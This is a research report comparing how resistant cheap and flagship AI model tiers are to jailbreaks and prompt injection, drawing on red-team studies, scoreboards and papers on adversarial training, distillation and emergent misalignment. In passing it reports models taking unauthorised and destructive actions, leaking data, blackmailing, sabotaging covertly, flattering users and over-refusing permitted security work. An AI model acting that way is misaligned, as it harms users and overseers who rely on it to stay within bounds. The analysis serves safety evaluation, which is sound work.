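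Terra did worse on the less severe flags. It concealed uncertainty, got round restrictions, leaked data and took destructive actions more often than GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. In what appears to be the message-board test, it tried to contact other agents in 65% of runs and took the unauthorised action in 11 of 80. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 1.25%, equivalent to one run in 80. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Terra's higher rate is also concerning because OpenAI sells this model, which is at the Critical cyber threshold, for routine desktop work, where it will read a lot of text written by strangers.

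### Tier, generation and training

These results help to separate three causes that a simple comparison of a cheap model with an expensive one mixes together.

Tier most clearly affects the models' capabilities and their resistance to biology jailbreaks. Astra, Sol and Luna had the same types of training at about the same time, but the cheaper the model, the less it resists these jailbreaks. Size is the obvious explanation, though OpenAI may also have spent more effort on Astra. It publishes neither the models' sizes nor how much effort went into each. Conduct does not follow the same order. GPT-6 Sol took unauthorised actions on the message board, while the larger Astra and the smaller Luna took none, which a simple effect of size would not explain.

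A new generation can matter much more than the tier. Luna resists nearly three-quarters of the biology attacks that defeated GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that launched at 50 times Luna's present input price. Even allowing for attacks that OpenAI aimed at older models, the budget tier almost certainly resists biology attacks better than the previous flagship. But each generation combines many changes, and some of them make models less safe. Failures on cyber requests from real chats rose for both Sol and Luna with GPT-6, then fell to 1.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.0% for GPT-6.1 Terra. When models of different sizes get worse together and then recover, the likely cause is something they share, such as training data or the way OpenAI grades answers during training.

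GPT-6.1 Sol is the best evidence that training itself affects how a model behaves. It has the same place in the range as GPT-6 Sol and came out within weeks of it, but it took unauthorised actions on the message board at about a ninth of the rate. GPT-6.1 Terra did no better than the older GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not keep to its scope well enough. A developer would have learned little about these models' conduct from their price or version number, and would have needed each model's own results.

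## What outside testers find when they compare tiers

Most of the results for the newer models come from the companies that sell them. Outside testers know less about how a model was made, but they can run the same attacks on every tier. Few of them set out to compare a company's cheap models with its flagship, so the useful comparisons have to be drawn from larger studies. In these comparisons, OpenAI's small models resist some kinds of attack better than the flagship and other kinds worse. Anthropic's tiers have similar scores, and few of the comparisons include Google's cheap models.

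### Cisco's attacks on 15 models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study published in May 2026 by the networking and security company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with two kinds of attack. In the single-turn test, every model received the same 2,006 prompts, with no follow-up. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could react to each answer, such as by taking on a role, rewording a refused request or escalating gradually. There were 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 per model. The results apply to the models alone, not to products that add system messages and content filters.

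| Provider | Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| | GPT-5.4 Mini | about 10% | 12.18% |
| | GPT-5.4 Nano | about 10% | 12.61% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.19–3.64% | 12.97% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19–3.64% | 13.53% |
| Amazon | Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| | Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
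| | Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The single-turn figures for Mini and Nano are estimates based on combined scores reported from Cisco's public leaderboard, which weights the two tests equally. For Sonnet and Haiku, the table shows the range for all the Claude models in the study.

The two tests gave opposite results for the GPT-5.4 models. Against single-prompt attacks, Mini and Nano failed roughly three and a half times as often as the flagship. When attackers could continue the conversation, they succeeded against the flagship about twice as often as against either small model.

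The 12.5-point multi-turn gap between GPT-5.4 and Mini is probably not due to chance. If every attack were an independent trial, the gap would be about five times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). Attacks within one conversation are probably related, but even if each of the roughly 97 conversations per model counts as a single trial, the gap is a little over twice the standard error.

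In the multi-turn test, cheaper Claude 4.5 models were easier to break, but only 2.4 points separated Haiku, the cheapest, from Opus, the most expensive, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The order reversed in the next generation, where Opus 4.6 was easier to break than Sonnet 4.6 (16.20% versus 13.36%), though that gap could also be chance.

Generation had a much larger effect among Amazon's models. Nova Lite and the smaller Nova Micro were about equally easy to attack. Attacks on Nova 2 Lite, the successor to Nova Lite, succeeded roughly half as often in a single turn and almost three-quarters less often over multiple turns.

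A model's reasoning setting can matter more than its tier. Conley and Chang tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off, and found a multi-turn rate of 43.47% with it on and 88.30% with it off. That gap is larger than any between tiers in the study. If the GPT-5.4 models ran at different levels of reasoning effort, that could explain some of the difference between them.

### Reading the GPT-5.4 result

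The multi-turn result has at least two possible explanations besides better safety training in the small models. A less capable model may lose track of a long manipulation, or give an answer too poor to count as a successful attack. It may also refuse more often in general, and the study doesn't measure over-refusal.

The results are also uncertain because Conley and Chang relied on success labels from Cisco's testing process without rechecking them. They warn that Cisco chose the prompts partly because they work, so the rates are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The single-turn and multi-turn tests also use different sets of attacks, which is probably why the Nova models did better in the multi-turn test. The difference between a model's two rates therefore does not isolate the effect of persistence.

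Cisco sells AI Defense, a product for protecting AI systems, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the study's findings are meant to inform that product. The study concludes that security has to move outside the model, which is where Cisco's product works. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about how vulnerable the models look overall. It is less of a reason to distrust the ranking within a family, because Cisco has nothing obvious to gain from making GPT-5.4 look worse than GPT-5.4 Mini.

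Cisco suggests on its blog that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn results tends to be wider at companies that publicly emphasise capability than at those that emphasise safety. The GPT-5.4 family doesn't fit this pattern well, because the same company made all the models, yet the flagship's gap is 22 points and the small models' gaps are about three.

### F5's monthly scoreboards

A second security company has tested many of the same models. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gives two scores out of 100, with higher scores meaning more resistance. CASI covers common jailbreaks and prompt injections, while ARS covers longer attacks on models working as agents. F5 sells the attack-testing product it uses to run the tests, so it has much the same commercial interest as Cisco.

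| Test and date | Flagship | Middle model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASI, GPT-5, October 2025 | 78.96 | 82.98 | 85.62 |
| CASI, GPT-5, January 2026 | 81.98 | 85.80 | 87.28 |
| CASI, GPT-5.4, April 2026 | 94.36 | 89.97 | 89.29 |
| CASI, GPT-5.4, May 2026 | 95.42 | 87.11 | 91.49 |
| CASI, Claude 4.5, January 2026 | 97.86 | 97.76 | 95.75 |
| CASI, Claude 4.5, March 2026 | 95.47 | 96.45 | 96.90 |
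| ARS, GPT-5, January 2026 | 81.88 | 90.08 | 89.33 |
| ARS, GPT-5.4, April 2026 | 85.68 | 91.90 | 87.22 |
| ARS, Claude 4.5, January 2026 | 98.05 | 95.01 | 94.57 |
| ARS, Claude 4.5, August 2026 | 88.71 | 88.62 | 90.61 |

For the GPT models, the middle and smallest columns are Mini and Nano. For Claude, they are Sonnet and Haiku.

F5's scores for GPT-5.4 fit Cisco's results. The flagship did best against common attacks, but both small models outperformed it in the longer, agent-style test, though Nano did so by only 1.5 points. Because two companies found the same reversal using different attacks, it is much less likely to be an accident of one set of prompts.

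In the GPT-5 generation, the small models did better than the flagship on both tests. OpenAI seems to have made the flagship much more resistant to common attacks between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, while the small models improved less. The ranking of the Claude 4.5 tiers changed between January and March on one test and between January and August on the other.

Small models may do well in agent safety tests partly because they lack skill. Microsoft's Phi-4 had by far the lowest capability score in the August ARS table, at 4.9%, but still ranked seventh for resistance. Cohere's Command R+ had looked safe on AgentDojo for a similar reason. GPT-5.4 Mini ranked first for resistance in the same ARS table, but its capability score was 16.6%, about half that of Claude Opus 4.5, so better defences don't fully explain its lead.

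F5's scores also vary too much to compare across months. GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 91.49 in May to 74.73 in June, then returned to 91.68 in August. F5 adds new attacks over time, which could cause swings like this. But many ARS scores stay identical for months, which suggests that F5 carried them over without retesting. The February and April CASI tables are also identical, so one is probably an error.

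F5 publishes only the top ten, which leaves out most of Google's results. In a comment on the March scores, it gives Gemini 3 Pro 64.44 and "Gemini Flash" 56.77, without saying which Flash model it tested. The flagship leads by almost eight points, but F5 had scored Gemini 3 at around 50 in December, so one model's score changed by more than the gap between the tiers.

### Scoreboards that can't rank the tiers

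0DIN, which collects reports of jailbreaks, publishes a scorecard for each model. Its scorecard *GPT-5 mini* rates the model low risk, at 15.6%, and shows 16 randomly sampled evaluations. Sixteen are too few to rank GPT-5 mini against GPT-5, particularly if each model gets a different sample. The ratings shown average about 2.5 on what appears to be a ten-point scale, while the headline score is 1.6.

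FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures how much money it takes to break a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks tried. FAR.AI tested only these four leading models. Testing budget models the same way would show whether a lower price per token also makes a model cheaper to break.

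### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company switched off some of its external filters for the tests. Anthropic tested OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, so the results give an outside comparison of two tiers from each provider.

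Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, had a Claude model converse with each OpenAI model in invented situations. Another Claude model scored about 1,250 conversations per model on how far the tested model cooperated with harmful requests. The researchers found o3 comparable to or better than Anthropic's models on most tests, but grouped o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. All the models except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

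This is reasonable evidence that o3 was harder to misuse than o4-mini, although Anthropic's summary is more favorable to o4-mini, describing both models as "aligned as well or better" than Claude overall. Some of o3's advantage came with more inappropriate refusals. Its rate was the highest of the models tested, at about 4% of conversations, all in extreme scenarios.

o4-mini did better on a blackmail test, blackmailing someone in 1% of runs compared with 9% for o3. Bowman and colleagues had to modify the test for these two models. They advise against using it to rank models because a model that didn't commit blackmail often did something else wrong. In a third test, where models were told to carry out hidden sabotage, o4-mini was more effective than its general ability would predict and o3 less so. Anthropic's software did not preserve either model's private reasoning between turns, which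 may have weakened both.

OpenAI (2025) found no consistent winner between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4:

- Both scored perfectly on a test of protecting a secret password.
- Sonnet 4 failed somewhat more often when a user pushed it to break its system message.
- Sonnet 4 did much better as a maths tutor told not to give away answers, but it had reasoning switched off and Opus 4 had it on.
- Sonnet 4 was among the best models on 13 agent tasks that tempted models to deceive or break rules. Opus 4 did worse on these with reasoning on than with it off.

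OpenAI's half also includes scores for o3 and o4-mini, but here OpenAI was testing its own models. OpenAI developed most of the agent tasks by looking for failures in its smaller reasoning models, which probably puts o4-mini at a disadvantage.

The exercise is most useful for showing that automated grading can mistake refusals for failures. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, tried each in about 20 disguised versions and had a model grade the answers. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the supposed failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors caused most of the difference. The grader tended to miss a refusal when the model politely redirected the user instead of declining outright. It made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

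The same error could distort a comparison between tiers. If a flagship tends to steer the user towards something harmless and the smaller model simply refuses, a grader that makes this error will make the smaller model look safer. Someone would have to read a sample of the GPT-5.4 transcripts from Cisco's study to rule this out.

### How long it takes to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute measures jailbreak resistance by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk on two years of this work, the institute's Xander Davies reported that his team had broken every model it had tried (Davies, 2025). One model took about ten minutes to break with an attack that was already public. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

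Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted work by the companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to the models getting smarter. Part of his evidence comes from a public attack competition run with Gray Swan. He compared each model's robustness in the competition with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found an R-squared of 0.097.

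R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Here, GPQA scores account for 9.7% of the variation in robustness, and the rest comes from other factors, including training, safeguards and chance. The correlation is the square root of R-squared, about 0.31. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error in predicting its robustness by only about 5%.

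A low R-squared shows that capability is a poor predictor, but that doesn't make effort a good one. Davies's better evidence for effort comes from attacks on a single model, where a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological misuse requests took around five hours and one for other harmful requests took about ten minutes. Since the model's size and general capability were the same in both cases, Davies attributes the difference to how much the company had invested in protecting each subject.

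Davies did not compare tiers. His statistic covers models from several companies, and large differences between companies can hide a consistent pattern within each one, so it can't show whether a flagship is more robust than smaller models from the same company. Suppose every company's flagship is more robust than its budget model, but the company with the strongest safeguards has the least capable models. Capability would then predict little about robustness across the whole group, even though it predicted the order perfectly within each company. An R-squared of 0.097 is therefore compatible with OpenAI's own results for GPT-6, where resistance to biology jailbreaks fell from Astra to Sol to Luna.

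The finding means that weak jailbreak resistance in budget models is at least partly the company's choice. A company can probably make a small model much harder to jailbreak if it pays for the work.

### Which pairs are usable

The table includes the outside comparisons of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.6 described earlier. "Quality" means how well the result supports a conclusion about tiers.

| Pair | Tester and subject | Which did better | Quality |
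|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | AgentDojo, prompt injection | Small model | Low: one attack wording, size of gap unclear |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | AgentHarm, harmful agent tasks | Flagship | Medium: large gap, but versions four months apart |
| o3 and o4-mini | Anthropic, misuse | o3 | Medium: many conversations, but a model graded them |
| o3 and o4-mini | Anthropic, blackmail | o4-mini | Low: modified test, not meant for ranking |
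| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI, several tests | Mixed | Low: reasoning settings differed |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Nano | F5, both tests | Small models | Medium: same order each month, one tester |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, Nano | Cisco single-turn, F5 CASI | Flagship | Medium: two testers agree, Cisco figures for small models estimated |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, Nano | Cisco multi-turn, F5 ARS | Small models | High for Mini, medium for Nano |
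| Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Cisco multi-turn, F5 both tests | Neither consistently | High: two testers, small gaps |
| Gemini 3 Pro and an unnamed Flash | F5 CASI | Pro | Low: one month, version unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller siblings | Anthropic, prompt injection | Sol | Low: a competitor ran the test |

Most of these models are no longer current. The Cisco and F5 results end in August 2026, before the release of Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The main outside evidence on Haiku 5.5 is Gray Swan's prompt-injection testing, which Anthropic published. No outside tester appears to have published a jailbreak comparison of GPT-6 Luna with GPT-6 Astra, or any jailbreak result for GPT-6.1 Terra or Hydrogen.

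No outside tester appears to have published a jailbreak or prompt-injection rate for any of Google's Flash-Lite models, and Google's own model cards don't give one either. Cisco's leaderboard listed 107 models in early August, including GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI had released without a system card, but the only Gemini model was Gemini 3 Pro. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had been on sale since March.

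## Experiments on model size: are smaller models easier or harder to make safe?

Size is one of several differences between commercial tiers. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow cleaner comparisons because a researcher can take several sizes from one family, give them the same extra training and run the same attacks on each. In these experiments, small models refuse fewer plainly harmful requests and give in more often to a skilled attacker. But they misunderstand some elaborate attacks and are less likely to become broadly harmful after narrow training.

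### Size without safety training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied two model families. Pythia is a set of research models with a common design and training data, tested from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a more capable family, tested from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. For most tests, the researchers turned the models into classifiers that sorted emails into spam and ordinary mail, sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and judged chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. The Pythia models also judged whether two strings matched and which of two words was longer.

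The attacker added a short string of tokens to the text to make the model change its answer. The main attack, GCG, chooses these tokens using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. Howe and colleagues counted only examples that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes didn't count as successful attacks.

On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. The other tasks didn't follow this pattern. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter version than against the 124-million-parameter one. On word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness.

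None of those classifiers had any safety training. The researchers also gave harmful questions to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had safety training, and each larger model resisted the attack better than the one below it. Before any attack, the 0.5-billion-parameter model refused 55.6% of the harmful questions, while the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98.1%. Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from the same safety training. That fits their other experiments, though the Qwen developers may also have trained the sizes differently.

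### Why larger models need fewer examples but more computation

Adversarial training means attacking a model and then training it to give the right answer to the attacked text. In each round, Howe and colleagues generated 200 new attacks on the current version of the model and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, a mix of attacks from the pool and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for every model size.

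Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, and so with fewer examples. A likely reason is that a large model already represents text in more detail, so it learns something more general from each example. But the computation needed to train on one example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with ten times the parameters of a smaller one that needs a third as many rounds would still take more than three times as much computation to train. Generating the attacks also takes more computation, because GCG runs the model many times to find each one.

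Which size is cheaper to harden therefore depends on how the company gets its attack examples. Examples written by skilled people are expensive, which favors a large model because it learns more from each one. When software generates the examples, computation is the main cost and the small model is cheaper.

The small model's protection may be narrower, however. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models against attack strings at the end of a prompt, then tested them with the string placed 90% of the way through the prompt. The large models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the string came at the start of the prompt, no model of any size resisted reliably. In contrast, training against random strings, a weak attack, helped small models somewhat against GCG, lowering the attack's success rate from above 95% to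 below 75%, but did little for large ones.

The attacker had the advantage at every model size tested. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, so very large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend, but that prediction extrapolates well beyond the sizes tested.

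### When a small model doesn't understand the attack

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 open chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. It used 70 harmful questions and 12 kinds of attack, one of which was simply asking the question directly. The correlation between model size and average attack success was +0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and +1 means larger models are always more vulnerable. A correlation this small could easily be due to chance.

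For two attacks that hide the question in long, meaningful text, the correlations were +0.44 (AutoDAN) and +0.50 (SimpleAdaptive), and neither is likely to be due to chance. The Qwen3 family shows how an average can mask opposite trends. Wang and colleagues included the family's 14-billion-parameter model as a larger baseline.

| Attack success against Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 14 billion |
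|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 35.7% | 24.3% | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| SimpleAdaptive | 41.4% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 95.7% |
| Crescendo | 30.0% | 38.6% | 38.6% | 45.7% |
| PAIR | 78.6% | 84.3% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 45.2% | 50.4% | 40.5% | 40.6% |

Crescendo starts with a harmless conversation and moves towards the harmful request in small steps. In PAIR, a second model writes the attack and rewrites it after each failure. With 70 questions, one answer changes a rate by 1.4 points, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the rise for SimpleAdaptive is much larger than that. AutoDAN didn't follow the same pattern in this family. It succeeded 70% of the time against the 1.7-billion-parameter model and only 10% against the 14-billion-parameter one.

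Wang and colleagues attribute the positive correlations to comprehension, since an attack that uses role-play, a set of rules or a long conversation works only if the model can understand it. Their clearest example is MobiLlama's half-billion-parameter model, which complied with 52.9% of harmful requests when asked directly but only 1.4% when Crescendo attacks were used. Being good at refusing can't explain the lower figure, because the model answered most of the same questions when they were asked directly.

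To test this explanation, the researchers scored how relevant each answer was to what the attacker wanted. The families that seemed to resist complex attacks gave the least relevant answers, and the relevance of their answers fell the most between direct requests and jailbreaks. A comparison of two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini also fits this explanation. The versions are the same size, but the one that can take in more text was about 15% more vulnerable to long attacks.

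Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated more strongly with vulnerability than size did. Models with higher scores complied with fewer plain harmful requests (correlation −0.71), but Crescendo attacks succeeded against them more often (+0.54). More capable models are better at recognising obvious harmful requests but also at following disguised ones.

### How the gap between attacker and target predicts success

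A cheap model may also face an attacker more capable than itself. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking language model with a target model. The attackers were 22 open models whose safety training the researchers had removed by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. The 29 targets kept their safety training and included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

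Each attacker made up to 25 attempts to get help with each of 50 harmful tasks. For every attacker-target pair, Panfilov and colleagues recorded the best result from up to four attack methods. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. The success rate fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker.

They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and converted each score to log-odds:

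logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The capability gap, δ, is the attacker's logit minus the target's. The median curve across most of the targets is:

logit(attack success) = 1.73δ − 0.79

When attacker and target are equally capable, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%.

Qwen2.5 can stand in for a commercial range, with its 72-billion model as the flagship and its 7-billion model as the budget tier. Without its safety training, the flagship scores 0.62 on MMLU-Pro. The ordinary 7-billion model scores about 0.45. If the flagship attacks its budget sibling:

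- capability gap: 0.49 − (−0.20) = 0.69
- logit of attack success: 1.73 × 0.69 − 0.79 ≈ 0.40
- predicted attack success: 1 / (1 + e^−0.40) ≈ 60%

When the cheap model attacks the flagship, the predicted success rate is about 12%. When the flagship attacks an ordinary copy of itself, the rate is about 30%, roughly half its predicted rate against the cheap model. These predictions come from the median curve, and the measured rate for a particular pair can differ.

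The curve also suggests that both models would be much easier to break with a stronger attacker. An attacker that scored 0.80 would succeed about 88% of the time against the 7-billion model and 67% of the time against the 72-billion one, and the larger model's relative advantage would be smaller. This is an extrapolation, since the strongest attacker in the study scored only about 0.62, but it is still a reason to retest old models that remain on sale, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

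The researchers used closed models only as targets, so no commercial flagship attacked another model from the same provider in these experiments. A commercial flagship would often refuse to write such attacks, but an attacker could instead use an open model without safety training.

Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable target models were safer, while Wang and colleagues found them more vulnerable to some attacks. The choice of attacks probably explains much of this difference. An attacker that rewrites its prompts can simplify one that the target didn't understand, and PAIR succeeded against the smallest Qwen3 model at least as often as against the largest. When a model is scored on the most successful of several attacks, misunderstanding one of them also does less to make a weak model look safe. A small model may therefore be protected from a fixed, complicated prompt because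 it doesn't understand it, but not from an attacker that keeps trying.

### Whether refusals survive distillation

Distillation could make the small model, or student, less safe if the student fails to learn the teacher's refusals or loses refusals it already had.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation makes small models stop refusing requests they previously refused. They took three small chat models that already had safety training and distilled a larger model from the same family into each, using 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. The small models learned from both the written answers and the larger models' next-token probabilities.

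The researchers also compared two versions of the training text, one with the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's in a normal chat and one without them. The table shows attack success on one safety test for each student, with every model tested in the normal chat format.

| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format |
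|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion (HarmBench) | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion (SORRY-Bench) | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion (HarmBench) | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

All three student models became much less safe after distillation in chat format, although the data contained nothing harmful. For Gemma and Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced safety about as much, so the teacher wasn't the cause. Only Llama lost considerably more safety with a teacher than without one. Safety probably fell because the training rewards answering every request and includes few or no refusals, and because the chat version uses the same format as real conversations.

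Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but their own follow-up supports a more limited claim. Attack success on SORRY-Bench rose by 2.3 points when only Gemma's student used the chat format and by 35.3 points when student and teacher both used it, so most of the increase came from the combination. Plain text protected refusals better but produced less useful students.

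Whether a student model learns to refuse harmful requests seems to depend on what the teacher's examples cover. DeepSeek made a set of small models by training Qwen models on reasoning written by its large R1 model. Wang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version complied with 51.4% of plain harmful requests and nearly always began its reasoning by working out how to answer. They also tested two other 1.5-billion-parameter students from the same teacher family, whose training included examples of reasoning about safety. Across all 12 attacks, the average success rates were 6.7% and 1.6% against these students, compared with 28.9% against DeepSeek's own 1.5-billion-parameter model. These three students are the same size, so size can't explain the difference.

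A student model can also learn to refuse without copying its teacher's over-refusal. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers adjusted a teacher's internal states to make it refuse. The adjusted teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but none of the four students over-refused. The researchers identified the students' refusals by searching for typical phrases, which could miss unusually worded ones.

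Unwanted traits can pass to the student as well. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work on "subliminal learning", in which a student picked up a teacher's hidden traits from data unrelated to those traits. It also notes that evaluations of distilled models check whether abilities carry over but not whether safety does. A provider that distils its flagship into a budget model can't rely on filtering the training data and has to test the student's safety.

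### Harmful generalisation from narrow training

Fine-tuning a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is the clearest example of a problem that gets worse as models get larger.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 sentences on subjects such as violence, power and deception. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of insecure code from the damage that any fine-tuning can do.

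The correlation between size and the amount of misalignment was 0.67, so size accounted for about 45% of the variation. Only two open models became misaligned in both training runs, and they had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. The trend therefore depends on a few very large models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models were, if anything, less misaligned, although that result wasn't statistically significant. There may be no trend in that range, where many small models probably fall.

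Training on reckless medical advice gave a stronger correlation, 0.90. But all 12 models in that experiment became significantly misaligned, so small models were affected too when the training data was closer to the harm being tested. Larger models also lost more truthfulness after the medical training, with a correlation of 0.72.

Developers can often avoid the misalignment that training on insecure code can cause. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein could prevent it by stopping early, and the model still kept at least 90% of the coding skill it had learned. They couldn't save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but training it more gently removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

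These results are a weaker guide to other kinds of bad behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein deliberately excluded sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, from their test. GPT-4o's largest change was on deception, but a single model can't show a trend with size. On reward hacking, they cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which larger models became more broadly misaligned than smaller ones after being trained to cheat. That work doesn't show whether larger models cheat more often without such training. Haiku 4.5's mixed results against Sonnet 4.5 don't settle that question either.

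### The case that small models are easier to make safe

The best argument for small models is that a company can train, attack and retrain one many times for the price of one round on a flagship. Wang and colleagues applied adversarial training to three of the more vulnerable models in their study, which had 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and average attack success fell from 58% to 10%. SimpleAdaptive, the attack used in the training, stopped working completely, but another attack, Crescendo, worked almost as well as before. Retraining a small model can therefore fix known weaknesses quickly and cheaply, but the company still has to discover each new kind of attack.

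Some evidence suggests that safety training is harder to remove from small models. Panfilov and colleagues removed it from the models they used as attackers, and found this easier with larger models and especially difficult with those of 0.5 billion to 1.5 billion parameters. But those small models often produced incoherent or repetitive text afterwards, so they may have been hard to retrain for any purpose. Gemma is also a strong counterexample, because it lost its refusals after harmless training.

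A small model may do less damage when an attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues found that many of the weaker families answered harmful questions with repetitive, generic text, while the 12-billion and 14-billion models gave more varied and detailed answers. This protection comes from a lack of skill, so it no longer applies to a budget model like GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI rates High in cybersecurity capability.

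Small models may also be worse at hiding what they are doing, as Haiku 5.5 was in Anthropic's sabotage tests, but this doesn't make them more likely to refuse a harmful request.

### The case that they are harder

Small models have trouble recognising harm. In the StableLM 2 family, two 1.6-billion-parameter models complied with 75.7% and 61.4% of plain harmful requests, compared with 18.6% for the 12-billion-parameter model. The larger model lost this advantage under the SimpleAdaptive jailbreak, which succeeded against it 94.3% of the time and less often against both small models.

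Training can outweigh size, however. In Panfilov and colleagues' study, four early Llama models, including the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, were far more robust than expected from their capability. The researchers think unusually heavy safety training is responsible. This robustness had a drawback, as Llama 2 is also known for refusing harmless requests. A small model probably faces this trade-off more often, because refusing broadly is easier than telling a malicious request from a legitimate one. Haiku 4.5's refusals of permitted security work fit this pattern.

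Training can also make a model less safe without changing its size. Many developers first train a model on good answers and then on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer one over the other. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of MiniCPM, a 2-billion-parameter model. The version without the second stage complied with 18.6% of plain harmful requests, compared with 45.7% for the version with it. The researchers suggest that the pairs rewarded helpfulness and contained too few examples of refusal.

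Making a model cheaper to run doesn't always make it less safe. Quantisation stores each parameter with less precision, which saves memory and computation. The best-performing method reduced attack success against Qwen2.5 models by 15.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that lower precision filters out some of the noise that attacks exploit, but didn't test this directly.

The case that small models are harder to make safe is stronger when safety means resisting a capable attacker who adapts. A small model trained on the same safety examples as a larger model from the same provider will probably end up less robust. If both models get the same computing budget instead, the difference could be small or even reversed, because the company can run many more rounds of training on the small model.

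### How far this applies to commercial tiers

The models Wang and colleagues tested are probably much weaker than today's commercial budget models. Haiku 5.5 can carry out long tasks on a computer, so it is unlikely to lose track of a jailbreak the way MobiLlama did. The multi-turn results for GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano could still be partly due to the models failing to follow the attack. Cisco could check this by scoring how relevant the small models' answers were to the attacker's goal, as Wang and colleagues did.

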